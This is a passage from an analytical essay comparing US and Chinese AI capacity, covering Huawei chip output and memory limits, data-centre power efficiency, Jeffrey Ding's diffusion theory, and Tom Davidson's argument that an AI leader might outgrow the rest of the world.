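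Neither company is its country's only supplier. Cambricon, another Chinese designer, planned to make about 500,000 AI chips in 2026, according to TechRadar's *This Chinese chip giant is boosting production*. But in the United States, Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of TPUs, the chips it makes with Google, in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is more than twice what Huawei will produce all year.

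The gap in performance starts with manufacturing. Huawei relies on the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, which cannot buy extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, the most advanced machines for printing circuits. SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the TSMC process that Nvidia will use for its new Rubin chips.

SMIC also has to discard a far larger share of its chips than TSMC. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimates that yield, the share of chips that work, is 26 percent for SMIC's 7-nanometre process and 90 percent at TSMC, according to Heffernan's *Sanctions are splitting the AI chip market in two*. If both companies' dies (the individual pieces of silicon) were the same size, SMIC would have to process about 3.5 times as many wafers to get the same number of working dies. Cambricon's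 reported yield is lower still, at 20 percent.

A chip designer can raise the yield by making each die smaller. In the simplest model, defects fall evenly across the wafer, and the yield Y of a die with area A is

Y = e^(−D × A),

where D is the number of defects per unit of area. Suppose that 26 percent of dies measuring 665 square millimetres work. Cutting the area to 400 square millimetres would raise the yield to about 44 percent. Huawei made this change in its dies between its 2025 chip and the Ascend 950, and Epoch AI thinks yield was the likely reason. The cost is that each die has less room for logic.

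However, China's shortage of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) seems to be a much tighter limit than low yields. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* calculated in 2025 that SMIC could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it devoted all its advanced capacity to them. Chinese firms stockpiled more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before American controls took effect in December 2024, and Epoch AI expects them to use up the stockpile in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips this year will use Chinese HBM.

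Huawei has partly worked around the HBM shortage through chip design. Half of this year's chips use slower, more plentiful memory, and Huawei intends them for reading a user's prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. It saves HBM for the chips that write the answer, because the model then has to fetch its parameters from memory repeatedly.

Epoch AI also estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. The gap with Nvidia is the ratio of the two companies' usable memory multiplied by the ratio of how much compute they pair with each gigabyte:

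- **2026:** 73 × 2.7 ≈ 200
- **2028:** 11 × 9 ≈ 100

China's memory makers would close most of their part of the gap in two years, but most of that gain would disappear because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Huawei's output would still be only about 1 percent of Nvidia's in 2028, but its total memory bandwidth, which matters when models write long answers, would rise from 1.4 to 3.2 percent of Nvidia's.

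Software widens the gap beyond what these figures measure. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek could not complete a training run for its R2 model on Huawei chips, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese delivery company Meituan claimed to have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* treats the claim as unverified. Huawei's software will probably improve as export controls push more Chinese developers to use it and report its faults.

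### Can cheap power make up for weaker chips?

Huawei compensates for weaker chips by connecting many of them into one large machine. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips across 16 racks, mostly with optical cables between the racks, while Nvidia's standard system has 72 chips in one rack. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force*, Huawei's system uses about four times as much power as Nvidia's and does 2.3 times less work per watt, so it delivers about 1.7 times as much compute.

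SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* argues that Huawei's design makes sense for a country with plenty of electricity. But the system also uses more than five times as many chips to deliver 1.7 times as much compute. Cheap power can make inefficient chips worth running, but it can't make up for a shortage of chips, and Huawei's approach makes that shortage worse.

Communication between chips can also slow larger systems. Any of the 72 chips in Nvidia's rack can send data to any other at full speed. Huawei's next system will connect 8,192 chips, with 64 in each rack, 16 racks in a group and eight groups. Chips far apart must share connections, so data sent between them may be delayed. The system could still perform well if software keeps the heaviest traffic between nearby chips, but Huawei has not published the figures needed to judge this.

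Two working data centres show how much extra power Chinese systems need. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts of power for its computing equipment, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* gives 1,112,000 H100-equivalents and 946 megawatts for the largest American site, in Memphis. That is

- Horinger: 81,000 ÷ 170 ≈ 476 H100-equivalents per megawatt
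- Colossus 2: 1,112,000 ÷ 946 ≈ 1,175 H100-equivalents per megawatt

so the Chinese site needs about 2.5 times as much power for the same compute. Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports the same ratio from SemiAnalysis. It could get worse. Epoch AI projects that a building due to open at Horinger in February 2028 will add only 37,000 H100-equivalents for 135 megawatts, which would be about 4.3 times as much power per unit of compute as Colossus 2 uses now. Both figures for Horinger are estimates that rely partly on satellite images of cooling equipment.

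Suppose American companies run 10 gigawatts of computing equipment all year. They would use about 88 terawatt-hours, or 2 percent of American generation. The table shows what China would need to match them at different ratios, including a round figure of three:

| Power per unit of compute (US = 1) | Power China needs | Energy per year | Share of Chinese generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 (Horinger now) | 25 GW | 219 TWh | 2.1% |
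| 3 (round figure) | 30 GW | 263 TWh | 2.5% |
| 4.3 (Horinger building due in 2028) | 43 GW | 377 TWh | 3.6% |

Cooling and other equipment would add roughly 30 percent in both countries, but neither would be using much of its electricity. At the measured ratio, China would need less than a quarter of the average output expected from the plants it added in 2025. Data centres in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, pay about 0.36 yuan, or five US cents, per kilowatt-hour. At that price, the extra 15 gigawatts would cost about $7 billion a year, which is small compared with the $102 billion that China's largest technology companies are investing in 2026.

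Chips would be much harder for China to find. At Colossus 2's efficiency, ten gigawatts would power about 11.8 million H100-equivalents. Nvidia makes that many in about six months, while Huawei would need 13 years at its 2026 rate. National electricity generation limits neither country at this scale, but the United States, which has the chips, may have to wait for grid connections. Reuters' *China's power edge brings mixed AI blessings* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data centres will be 44 gigawatts short between 2025 and 2028. According to Világgazdaság, Chinese builders usually finish a data centre in 12 to 18 months, compared with 18 to 24 in the United States.

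The trade would become less attractive if Nvidia's lead in efficiency kept growing. Nvidia claims that Rubin delivers 5.4 times as much performance per megawatt as the chips it replaces. If that were true for all work and Chinese chips did not improve, the ratio would rise from 2.5 to about 13, and China would need more than 130 gigawatts to match 10 American ones. This is an extreme case, because Huawei's chips will improve, but it shows that a large grid can make up for a fixed efficiency gap much more easily than a growing one.

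### Idle data centres

China has left many data centres underused despite its shortage of chips. Reuters reported in July 2025, citing unnamed sources, that some ran at only 20 percent of capacity. Many were built under a 2021 plan called "Eastern Data, Western Compute", which moved computing to western regions with cheap power and sent the data along fibre-optic cables. The connections were too slow for services that need immediate responses. China's data-centre plan for 2021 to 2023 had already aimed to raise utilisation substantially, according to The Strategist, an Australian policy site.

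The idle centres are good evidence that cheap electricity and new buildings do not guarantee useful compute, but weaker evidence about China today. Its data centres used an average of 19 gigawatts in 2025, a large share of the 24 gigawatts of capacity SemiAnalysis now counts. Even though idle servers also draw power, 20 percent use is therefore very unlikely to be typical. Demand has also grown since then, and Világgazdaság reports that AI agents' need for computing is raising the price of renting chips in China. At Horinger, Epoch AI's projection assumes that equipment fills about 76 percent of the racks.

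China could be short of chips for training AI models and still have enough for serving users. Li (2026), in *GT Economic Investigates*, describes a new cluster in Zhengzhou with 100,000 Chinese-made chips. If used for nothing else, it could reportedly meet 5 to 10 percent of the country's demand for AI-generated text. If so, one to two million such chips would meet all of that demand. An analyst at Bernstein, an investment research firm, told Reuters that China's supply of the less powerful chips used to serve users would exceed demand by 2028. The growth of AI agents makes that forecast less convincing, but a country that mainly wants to use AI widely may need far fewer advanced chips than one that wants to develop the most advanced models.

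### Using another country's electricity

A country that lacks power or chips at home can use data centres abroad. Chinese companies do this mainly to reach American chips. The Institute for Progress estimates that they have access to about 1 million H100-equivalents through foreign cloud services in 2026, rising to 2.8 million by the end of 2027. The first figure is more than a fifth of all the compute available to China now, and the second would be almost a third next year. At Colossus 2's efficiency, the current 1 million would need less than one gigawatt, so China gains a lot of compute while using little of its neighbours' electricity.

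In 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, trained models on Nvidia chips in local data centres and planned to take the models home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Energy Daily summarised. Some chips sent to Malaysia may also have gone on to China. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling.

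American companies also build abroad, where they can find energy, money and quicker approval. In Abu Dhabi, the local company G42 is working with Microsoft and OpenAI on what will be the largest data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Europe 2031 counts almost 24 gigawatts of very large projects planned outside the United States, China and Europe, though it describes them as more likely to run into problems. If American companies can build in the Gulf with American chips, a slow grid at home matters less.

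Foreign electricity can make up for a shortage at home for years, but compute abroad is easier to lose than compute at home because access depends on the host country, the chip supplier and the stability of the region. After the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese firms in late 2026, data centres in Asia were left with spare capacity, and the Chinese developer Zhipu reportedly delayed new models because it could not get enough chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*. For American projects in the Gulf, the risk is war. In April 2026, during the war in Iran, Epoch AI wrote that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data-centre construction and disrupt Gulf investment in AI, though it would probably not derail the wider expansion.

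### If the chip gap closes first

Supporters of the energy case reply that chips and power grids change at different speeds. A contributor to the LessWrong discussion *Serving LLM on Huawei CloudMatrix* argues that China has a serious chance of overtaking the United States in compute after 2030, because it may have working EUV machines by then while American power shortages get worse. Heffernan also expects energy to decide who leads. He estimates that the Huawei chips made since 2025 can use at most about a tenth of China's data-centre capacity by the end of 2026, so China has room for many more as soon as it can make them. Reuters adds that every American project waiting for power gives China more time to improve its chips.

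Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario for Chinese memory gives this reply some support. In it, China has 18 times as much HBM production capacity at the end of 2030 as at the end of 2026, and Huawei makes 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030. That would still be less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects from Nvidia in 2028. But Huawei would then need only a year, instead of 13, to make enough chips to match the 10 American gigawatts in the example. China would need tens of gigawatts of new data-centre power every year, so its ability to build power capacity quickly would matter much more.

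A war or embargo could also interrupt the American supply of chips, because the United States depends on TSMC's factories in Taiwan and on critical minerals from China. This would not necessarily help China, which Epoch AI estimates is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in semiconductor supply. The grid gap might shrink if American utilities build faster or companies generate more of their own power.

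Chinese production of HBM is the most useful early sign. Epoch AI's forecast relies on an estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will devote 100,000 wafers a month to HBM by the end of 2028, up from 5,000 at the end of 2025. Reaching that level early, with good yields, would mean China was ahead of the forecast. Huawei's announcements are less reliable evidence, though the company has already brought forward one chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027.

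The case that industrial and energy capacity decide AI leadership would be stronger if Huawei's output rose well above 4 percent of Nvidia's without foreign memory, or if a Chinese laboratory trained a frontier model entirely on domestic chips. Huawei has already become the largest source of AI computing power inside China, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, but this happened because official Nvidia exports stopped, so it is little evidence that Huawei is catching up. Large numbers of advanced chips sitting in storage in the United States for lack of power would also support the energy case. If that became common while China was filling its new data centres with its own chips, the case would be much stronger than it is in 2026.

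## The case that use across the economy decides

A country could have plenty of chips and electricity and still gain little from AI if few of its companies used it. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks wide use decides which country benefits most from a major new technology. In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he argues that the countries that took the economic lead in past industrial revolutions were the ones that spread the key technology through their whole economies, even if they hadn't invented it. He builds on Kennedy's link between economic strength and power by trying to explain where economic strength comes from.

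His argument applies only to general-purpose technologies. In *China's AI Implementation Gap*, Ding lists three features of these technologies: they keep improving for a long time, have many uses in many industries, and need further inventions in those industries before they raise productivity. Electricity, for example, raised productivity only once people had also improved power generation, reorganised factories and developed appliances such as refrigerators.

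Ding thinks AI qualifies as a general-purpose technology, and cites a study of job advertisements that found machine learning more likely to be one than 3D printing, nanotechnology or blockchain. He doesn't think electric vehicles qualify. In China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding*, he points out that AI is changing the electric-vehicle industry, for instance by predicting when vehicles need maintenance, while electric vehicles are not changing AI. He therefore doubts that China's lead in electric cars will do much for its long-term growth.

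### Ding's theory and leading-sector theory

Ding argues against leading-sector theory, which holds that a country rises by dominating innovation in the most important new industries. *From Laboratory to Hegemony*, the Foundation for American Innovation's review of his book, quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary of this older view, which is that great powers reached the top through a near-monopoly on such innovation.

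The theories differ on where the economic gains arise. In leading-sector theory, they come from the new industry itself, whose firms earn monopoly-like profits as long as foreign rivals can't match them. In Ding's theory, most of the gains come from the many industries that use the technology. If a new industry makes up 3 percent of an economy and doubles its output without more workers or equipment, total output rises by 3 percent. If the new technology instead makes 60 percent of the economy 10 percent more productive, total output rises by 6 percent, even if foreign companies sell most of the technology.

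The gains also arrive at different times. A leading sector brings the largest gains in its early years, before other countries learn to copy it, while a general-purpose technology brings little at first because firms need time to find uses for it and change how they work. Ding expects this to take decades. If he is right, inventing a technology first matters much less than leading-sector theory implies, since rivals have years to learn it before most of the gains appear.

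The theories also favour different institutions. A country that wants to dominate a leading sector needs outstanding scientists, heavy spending on research and a way to keep its discoveries from leaking out. Ding puts more weight on what he calls skill infrastructure, the schools and training programmes that produce large numbers of ordinary engineers who can apply the technology. In *Jeffrey Ding on the Diffusion of AI Technology*, an interview with Wang (2025), he suggested that for AI these could include community colleges. Universities and companies also need to exchange ideas, so that engineers learn what each industry needs.

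Ding criticises American export controls on AI chips for following leading-sector logic, because they aim to keep cutting-edge technology away from China. He would rather the government help American companies adopt AI. But the controls may matter under his own theory too, since Chinese companies need chips to run AI, and a shortage could slow the spread of AI through China's economy.

### Three industrial revolutions

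Both theories predict that Britain would lead the first Industrial Revolution. In leading-sector theory, the lead came from Britain's dominance of new industries such as cotton textiles. Ding attributes it to the spread of machinery across many industries. Britain was ahead in both respects, so its success alone can't show which theory is right. Ding's evidence is about how Britain took the lead. According to *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a roundtable on his book, British associations supported a large class of mechanical and civil engineers and connected them with scientists and entrepreneurs. Mechanics' institutes taught practical skills in night lectures. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that he does not claim to explain Britain's rise as a whole, only how technology contributed to its lead in productivity.

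The theories differ more clearly on the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914. Germany had the leading chemical industry and many of the best scientists, so leading-sector theory predicts that it would overtake Britain as the economic leader. Ding's theory favours the United States because it used machine tools in almost every branch of industry. These tools cut metal precisely enough to make interchangeable parts, so workers could assemble products without filing each piece to fit. The United States grew faster than either Britain or Germany and took the lead. But it also had far more land and a larger home market than Germany, so the spread of machine tools was not the only difference between them.

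In the late twentieth century, many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because it was strong in semiconductors and consumer electronics. Leading-sector theory makes the same prediction. Ding's theory instead predicts that the country that made better use of computers across its wider economy would lead, which was the United States. Japanese productivity growth stalled in the 1990s.

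The most useful evidence from this case is total factor productivity, the part of output that the amounts of labour and capital do not explain. In the industries that produced information technology, it grew about as fast in Japan as in the United States. But Japan lagged far behind in industries that used the technology heavily, according to China Leadership Monitor. Ding's theory predicts this pattern. A general Japanese slump would not obviously explain it, since a slump should have hurt the producers too.

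David Kang, an international relations scholar, offers a simpler explanation in the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues. He says Japan had too few people to match the American economy, and that its governments avoided necessary reforms. China has four times as many people as the United States, so its economy would be as large with only a quarter of the income per person.

Ding replies that Japan's challenge was serious. In the early 1990s its income per person peaked at around 85 percent of the American level and its total output reached 71 percent, while China's output is now around 65 percent. These figures can't all be on the same basis, because Ding puts Japan's population at about half of America's, and half the people with 85 percent of the income would produce just over 40 percent of the output. Presumably the 71 percent was calculated at market exchange rates, when the yen was very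 strong, and the 85 percent was adjusted for differences in prices. With the same adjustment, China's economy is already larger than America's, so Kang seems right that China is a bigger challenger than Japan ever was. But this does not explain why Japan fell behind mainly in the industries that used computers.

### China's diffusion deficit

Ding says a country has a diffusion deficit if it is good at producing new technology but much worse at spreading it among its own firms. His historical example is the Soviet Union, whose scientific achievements led outsiders to overestimate its technological strength. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China’s Diffusion Deficit* (2024) restates his claim that China today resembles the Soviet Union of the 1960s in this respect.

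To measure the deficit, he took the 2020 edition of the Global Innovation Index, a ranking of countries by a United Nations agency, and sorted its indicators into two groups. The innovation group includes the quality of a country's top three universities and the research spending of its top three companies. The diffusion group includes links between universities and businesses. He then averaged each country's world rank across the indicators in each group. Ding (2023), in *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, presented the results to the United States Senate along with several other comparisons:

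| Measure | China | United States | Data from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank, innovation | 13.8 | 11.9 | 2020 |
| Average rank, diffusion | 47.2 | 26.9 | 2020 |
| Rank in access to and use of information technology | 83 | 16 | 2017 |
| Firms using cloud computing | less than half the US rate | over 85% | 2018 |
| Universities with a researcher published at a leading AI conference | 29 | 159 | 2020–2021 |

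The two countries are less than two places apart on innovation but about 20 apart on diffusion. Both do worse on diffusion than on innovation, so the American advantage is relative. The averages also measure conditions that should help technology spread, not how many companies use it. The testimony draws on Ding's (2024) journal article *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, which makes the argument in full.

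All of these data predate the release of ChatGPT, and some of the evidence is now out of date. Ding told the Senate that Chinese businesses had been slow to adopt industrial robots, citing Chinese reports from 2019 and 2020, but China now leads the world in installing them. He also said that Chinese language models trailed foreign ones by years, while Dan Wang now puts American laboratories six to nine months ahead. A smaller gap in models is compatible with Ding's theory that invention matters less than use, but the robot installations are direct evidence about use.

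Cloud computing is central to why Ding expects the United States to spread AI through its economy better than China. A company that uses cloud services can try a model cheaply by renting access to it; otherwise it may have to buy and maintain its own servers. In 2013, only 5 percent of small and medium-sized Chinese companies used cloud hosting. Ding blames this partly on internet censorship and rules that keep data inside China, which make foreign services hard to use. He also says large state-owned companies worry about the security of their data.

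Political control may slow generative AI in a similar way, because a model that answers any question can easily produce text the Chinese government forbids. Draft rules from April 2023 would have made developers verify the truth of their training data, which is nearly impossible for text collected from the whole internet. The government later relaxed some of these rules. Ding also cites an official estimate that China is short of five million AI workers, and reports that many universities lack the computing resources to give students practical experience.

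China's recent productivity record suggests a wider problem. Total factor productivity grew 2.8 percent a year in the decade before the 2008 financial crisis, but only 0.7 percent a year in the decade after. Ding acknowledges that growth slowed in many other countries too. In April 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention, he told Wang it was still too early to tell how well China would adopt AI at scale.

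### Why electric motors took decades to pay off

Deployment lag is the time between a capability's first appearance and its productive use at scale. The standard example comes from the economic historian Paul David's *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). The first central power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1899 electric motors still provided less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories. Their share reached half roughly two decades later.

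Factories had used a large steam engine to turn long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Many owners at first replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts, which brought only modest savings. The larger gains came after they gave each machine its own motor. They could then arrange machines in the order of the work, stop one without stopping the rest, and use lighter single-storey buildings. But this often required a new factory, and few owners wanted to tear down an old one that still worked. Engineers and managers also had to learn how to design and run the new factories.

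Computers followed a similar path. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. The gains appeared in American statistics in the 1990s.

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also expect AI to take decades to spread through the economy. In their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption by people and organisations. A model can improve in months, but a hospital still has to learn when it can trust the model, change its procedures and satisfy regulators. One tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, performed much worse in hospitals than its developer had claimed and missed about two thirds of cases.

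Narayanan and Kapoor also warn against using the number of users to measure economic effect. They cite a survey in which 40 percent of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this use accounted for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Use has grown a great deal since then, so the survey is a poor guide to how much work AI does in late 2026, but it shows that many people can use AI without using it for much of their work.

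### How widely companies and people use AI

Estimates of how many businesses used AI in 2025 vary widely with who was surveyed and what counted as use. In the autumn, about 10 percent of firms told the US Census Bureau that they used AI to produce goods or services. The Bureau then asked about use in any business function, and by the end of the year the figure was about 18 percent. Most of that increase came from the new question. In a 2025 international survey by the consultancy McKinsey, 88 percent of organisations reported using AI in at least one business function. That figure is higher partly because many of McKinsey's respondents are large companies, while the Census sample represents all American employers, most of which are small.

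McKinsey's other results fit the idea of a deployment lag better than its headline figure does. Only about a third of organisations had begun to expand AI beyond trials, and fewer than four in ten reported any effect on their overall earnings. It seems companies can start using AI very quickly but need a long time to get much out of it.

China has made wide use of AI a national goal. The government's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for AI in science, industry, consumption, public services, government and international cooperation. It aims for new AI devices, agents and similar applications to reach a penetration rate of more than 70 percent by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. The plan doesn't define precisely what counts toward these targets.

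Official figures show rapid growth in use by individuals in China. The China Internet Network Information Center, a state body, counted 602 million users of generative AI in December 2025, or 42.8 percent of the population, up from 249 million a year earlier. Microsoft estimated that only about 16 percent of working-age people in China used it in the second half of 2025, but that estimate probably misses many users of Chinese services. Microsoft's estimate for the United States in 2026 is 33 percent, so China would be ahead by the official figure but far behind by Microsoft's.

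Neither number measures how much Chinese companies use AI in their work, so we can't tell from them whether the diffusion deficit still exists. In the roundtable by Drezner and colleagues, historian of technology Victor Seow asks what counts as successful uptake, and by whose metrics. The question matters especially for the AI Plus plan, because officials who have to meet a target have a reason to count light use as adoption. A better test would compare similar companies in both countries by how much of their work AI does and whether their productivity rises.

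### Objections to Ding's theory

Three industrial revolutions are few cases for a general theory of how countries rise. Historians can find many differences between any two countries, and it is easier to credit a country's schools after it has succeeded. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two political scientists in the roundtable, say they wish Ding had specified which training systems work before looking at the results. Ding concedes that he does not give a precise design, because the institutions changed from night lectures in the first Industrial Revolution to computer science degrees in the third. He says they always served to broaden the supply of engineering skills.

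Wei and Solingen also note that Ding's book partly answers the worry about the small number of cases with a statistical test of the link between training in software engineering and the spread of computers across a wider set of countries. The test makes it more plausible that skills help technology spread. It doesn't cover the other half of the theory, that faster spread changes which country leads, and for that Ding still relies on the few historical cases.

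Drezner objects that governments can't use the theory if they can only recognise a general-purpose technology decades later. If green energy turned out to have wider uses than AI, a country might have trained the wrong engineers. Ding replies that researchers can identify such technologies early, though imperfectly. One method searches patents for words related to a technology and counts how many fields they appear in.

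China has spread several technologies extremely fast, including high-speed rail and mobile payments. Ding accepts that these were successes but considers them exceptions to a broader diffusion deficit. He told China Leadership Monitor that central direction can work for something like high-speed rail, while a general-purpose technology has to reach small and medium-sized companies through market forces. In ChinaFile's *U.S. May Be Overstating China’s Technological Prowess*, he attributes much of the deficit to remnants of central planning in Chinese science and technology.

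This reply works better for railways than for payments. A government can decide to build a railway, but mobile payments spread because private companies persuaded millions of shops and market stalls to accept them. China can evidently spread a cheap, easy-to-use technology through small businesses. But scanning a payment code is much simpler than reorganising a company around AI, so the example weakens Ding's claim without refuting it.

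AI might also shorten the lag by doing much of the work of adoption itself. Wei and Solingen ask whether AI differs from earlier technologies because its self-replication could drive its spread. Ding's response in the roundtable does not address this question. A company that adopts new software today pays people to connect it to old databases, rewrite procedures and train staff. A capable AI agent could do much of this work, whereas an electric motor could not redesign the factory around it. Aschenbrenner expects that companies will be able to bring in AI systems much as they would hire a remote employee, with little reorganisation.

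Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that many of the delays have little to do with a shortage of labour. Companies have to find out whether a system is reliable, somebody has to accept legal responsibility for its mistakes, and some lessons come only from real-world use. These limits are probably strongest in medicine and other fields where errors are dangerous, and weaker in office work that people can check easily. Factories also need new equipment. Manufacturing makes up about a quarter of China's economy and a tenth of America's, so AI that spreads first through offices would probably help the United States sooner.

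If AI takes over much of its own adoption, Ding's main reason for favouring the United States becomes weaker, because a country would need fewer trained engineers to spread it. Compute would matter more, since each company would need enough to run its AI workers. The United States has about seven times as much, so Ding's conclusion could still be right for a different reason. If adoption still takes decades, a lead of six to nine months in models should have little effect on which economy gains most. Ding limits this reasoning to economic growth and told the Senate that it has less bearing on military power, where being first may matter more.

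## Whether an early lead grows or is lost

Ding expects rivals to have years to catch up with the inventor of a new technology, while Aschenbrenner expects AI research by AI to turn a lead of months into an enormous one. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers whether the leading country in AI could come to produce nearly all of the world's output by growing faster, without attacking anyone. He calls the post speculative and acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth very much.

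### When larger economies grow faster

In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. Two countries that grow at the same rate keep the same relative size, so an economy eight times as large as another is still eight times as large a century later.

AGI might change this by letting a country spend its output on chips and robots, whose labour then produces more output. Reinvestment alone would still give exponential growth, but at a higher rate. The growth rate itself rises over time if the extra labour also improves technology, so that each new machine produces more than the last.

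In the simplest version of this idea, an economy's growth rate is proportional to its size. If Y is output and a is a constant,

dY/dt = aY².

Dividing both sides by Y² and integrating gives 1/Y(t) = 1/Y0 − at, or

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − aY0t),

where Y0 is output at the start. Take two separate economies with a = 0.05 and starting outputs of 2 and 1. The larger one initially grows by 10 percent a year and the smaller one by 5 percent.

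| Year | Larger economy | Smaller economy | Larger economy's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1 | 67% |
| 5 | 4 | 1.33 | 75% |
| 8 | 10 | 1.67 | 86% |
| 9 | 20 | 1.82 | 92% |
| 9.9 | 200 | 1.98 | 99% |

Most of the change comes at the end. In year nine the larger economy needs only six months to double again, while the smaller one grows by about 9 percent a year. In year ten the equation gives the larger economy infinite output, so the equation can only describe growth before the economy reaches some physical or technological limit.

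The argument therefore holds only if growth becomes very fast before it reaches such a limit. Otherwise, the lead stays modest. Davidson gives the example of a country whose output is 50 percent larger than its rival's. At today's growth of about 3 percent a year, that country is 14 years ahead. If both countries follow the same accelerating path, the leader stays 14 years ahead. Once output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, so the leader's output is 128 times its rival's.

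### Why the leader needs half of world output

The equation treats each country as self-contained, but countries that trade and share technology grow more like a single economy, so their growth depends on the size of the trading bloc. Forethought puts the United States at about 25 percent of world output. If every country got the same AI at once and the others traded with each other, their combined economy, with 75 percent of output, would outgrow the United States. A country with more than half of world output could stop trading with everyone else and still pull away. It could also threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate better terms.

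Davidson thinks a lead in AI could allow one country to produce half of the world's output, which no country does today. He points out that Britain's share of world output rose about eightfold with the Industrial Revolution. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's, and multiplying that ratio by eight gives 8 to 3, or 73 percent of world output. The same calculation raises China's share from 20 percent to two thirds, which he finds especially plausible if very advanced AI requires a huge industrial build-out.

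The comparison with Britain is weak because Britain's eightfold rise, from 1500 to 1900, began long before the Industrial Revolution. But a much smaller rise would be enough. The United States would have to triple its output relative to everyone else's, and China would have to quadruple its own.

An alliance might already be large enough. Davidson's round figures for the United States (25 percent), the European Union (15), Japan (4), Britain (3), Canada (2) and Australia (1.5) add up to 50.5 percent, a bare majority, although the list leaves out South Korea and Taiwan. The members would have reason to fear each other, because if 51 of 100 equal partners can leave the other 49 behind, 26 of those 51 can then do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold such a bloc together, and that a single country's government could stop its regions from breaking away.

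Cutting off trade would be expensive because no country makes everything it needs. The United States, for example, would have to rediscover much of what ASML, the Dutch maker of EUV machines, has learned. Davidson imagines output falling to a third of its previous level everywhere for a while, which would leave each country's share unchanged. He thinks a country might accept this if its economy were about to double every year or faster. But the losses could be uneven. If a country with 60 percent of world output lost two thirds of it and the rest of the world lost one third, the country's share would drop to 43 percent.

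### Why the leader has to try

Davidson finds leakage of technology the most convincing objection to his argument. The leader has to invent things, while followers can copy them, which helped Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States for decades. A version of the equation shows how much leakage could matter. Suppose each country's growth rate depends on its own output plus some fraction of the other's, because part of what one country learns reaches the other. If the two economies again start at 2 and 1, then by the time the larger one has grown tenfold its share of their combined output is:

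- **No leakage:** 92 percent
- **Half leaks:** 78 percent
- **Everything leaks:** 67 percent, the same as at the start

Davidson expects much of an early US lead to leak to other countries by default. AI can do mental work, but for a long time it will need factories, materials and manual labor, most of which are outside the United States. American AI companies would compete to sell their services to whoever has them. For example, American AI might teach workers in a German factory to build advanced robots, and those robots, and the next ones they helped build, would be in Germany.

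To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that would make the country richer, accepting lower output now for a larger share later. It would also risk losing those customers to Chinese AI companies. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only through a deliberate and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. He thinks the most likely version is the United States and its allies extending their controls on AI chips to outgrow authoritarian countries. A small group that had seized power in a coup might also try it.

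Even a very large lead could be temporary, since followers would catch up once the leader reached the limits of technology. Davidson responds that the leader could make its advantage permanent by claiming resources in space, because less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. He leaves open whether a country with 60 percent of world output could claim much more than 60 percent of those resources.

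A larger economy also doesn't guarantee control over other countries. A critic in the post's discussion pointed out that the American economy is already about 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times the size of North Korea's, yet the United States dominates neither, largely because they have nuclear weapons. Davidson agreed that he should have addressed this, but replied that a large enough economic lead would bring a technological lead, which would probably at some point let the leader destroy a rival's ability to retaliate.

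### A head start of a few months

An intelligence explosion could give a country a lead even without a large economy. Once AI systems can do AI research as well as people, a laboratory can run huge numbers of them as researchers. They produce a better model, and copies of that model do the research better still. A rival six months behind still relies mainly on people, so it falls further behind in capability every month, however hard it works.

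A commenter who had worked on *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress, argued that Davidson overestimates leakage because people copy at human speed. If technology in the leading country advanced a hundred times faster than normal, foreign engineers would still need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Secrets would also be safer, because AI systems would hold them instead of employees whom rivals could hire or recruit as spies. The commenter thought that a head start of years, and perhaps of months, could let even a small state such as Israel outgrow every other country, as long as nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

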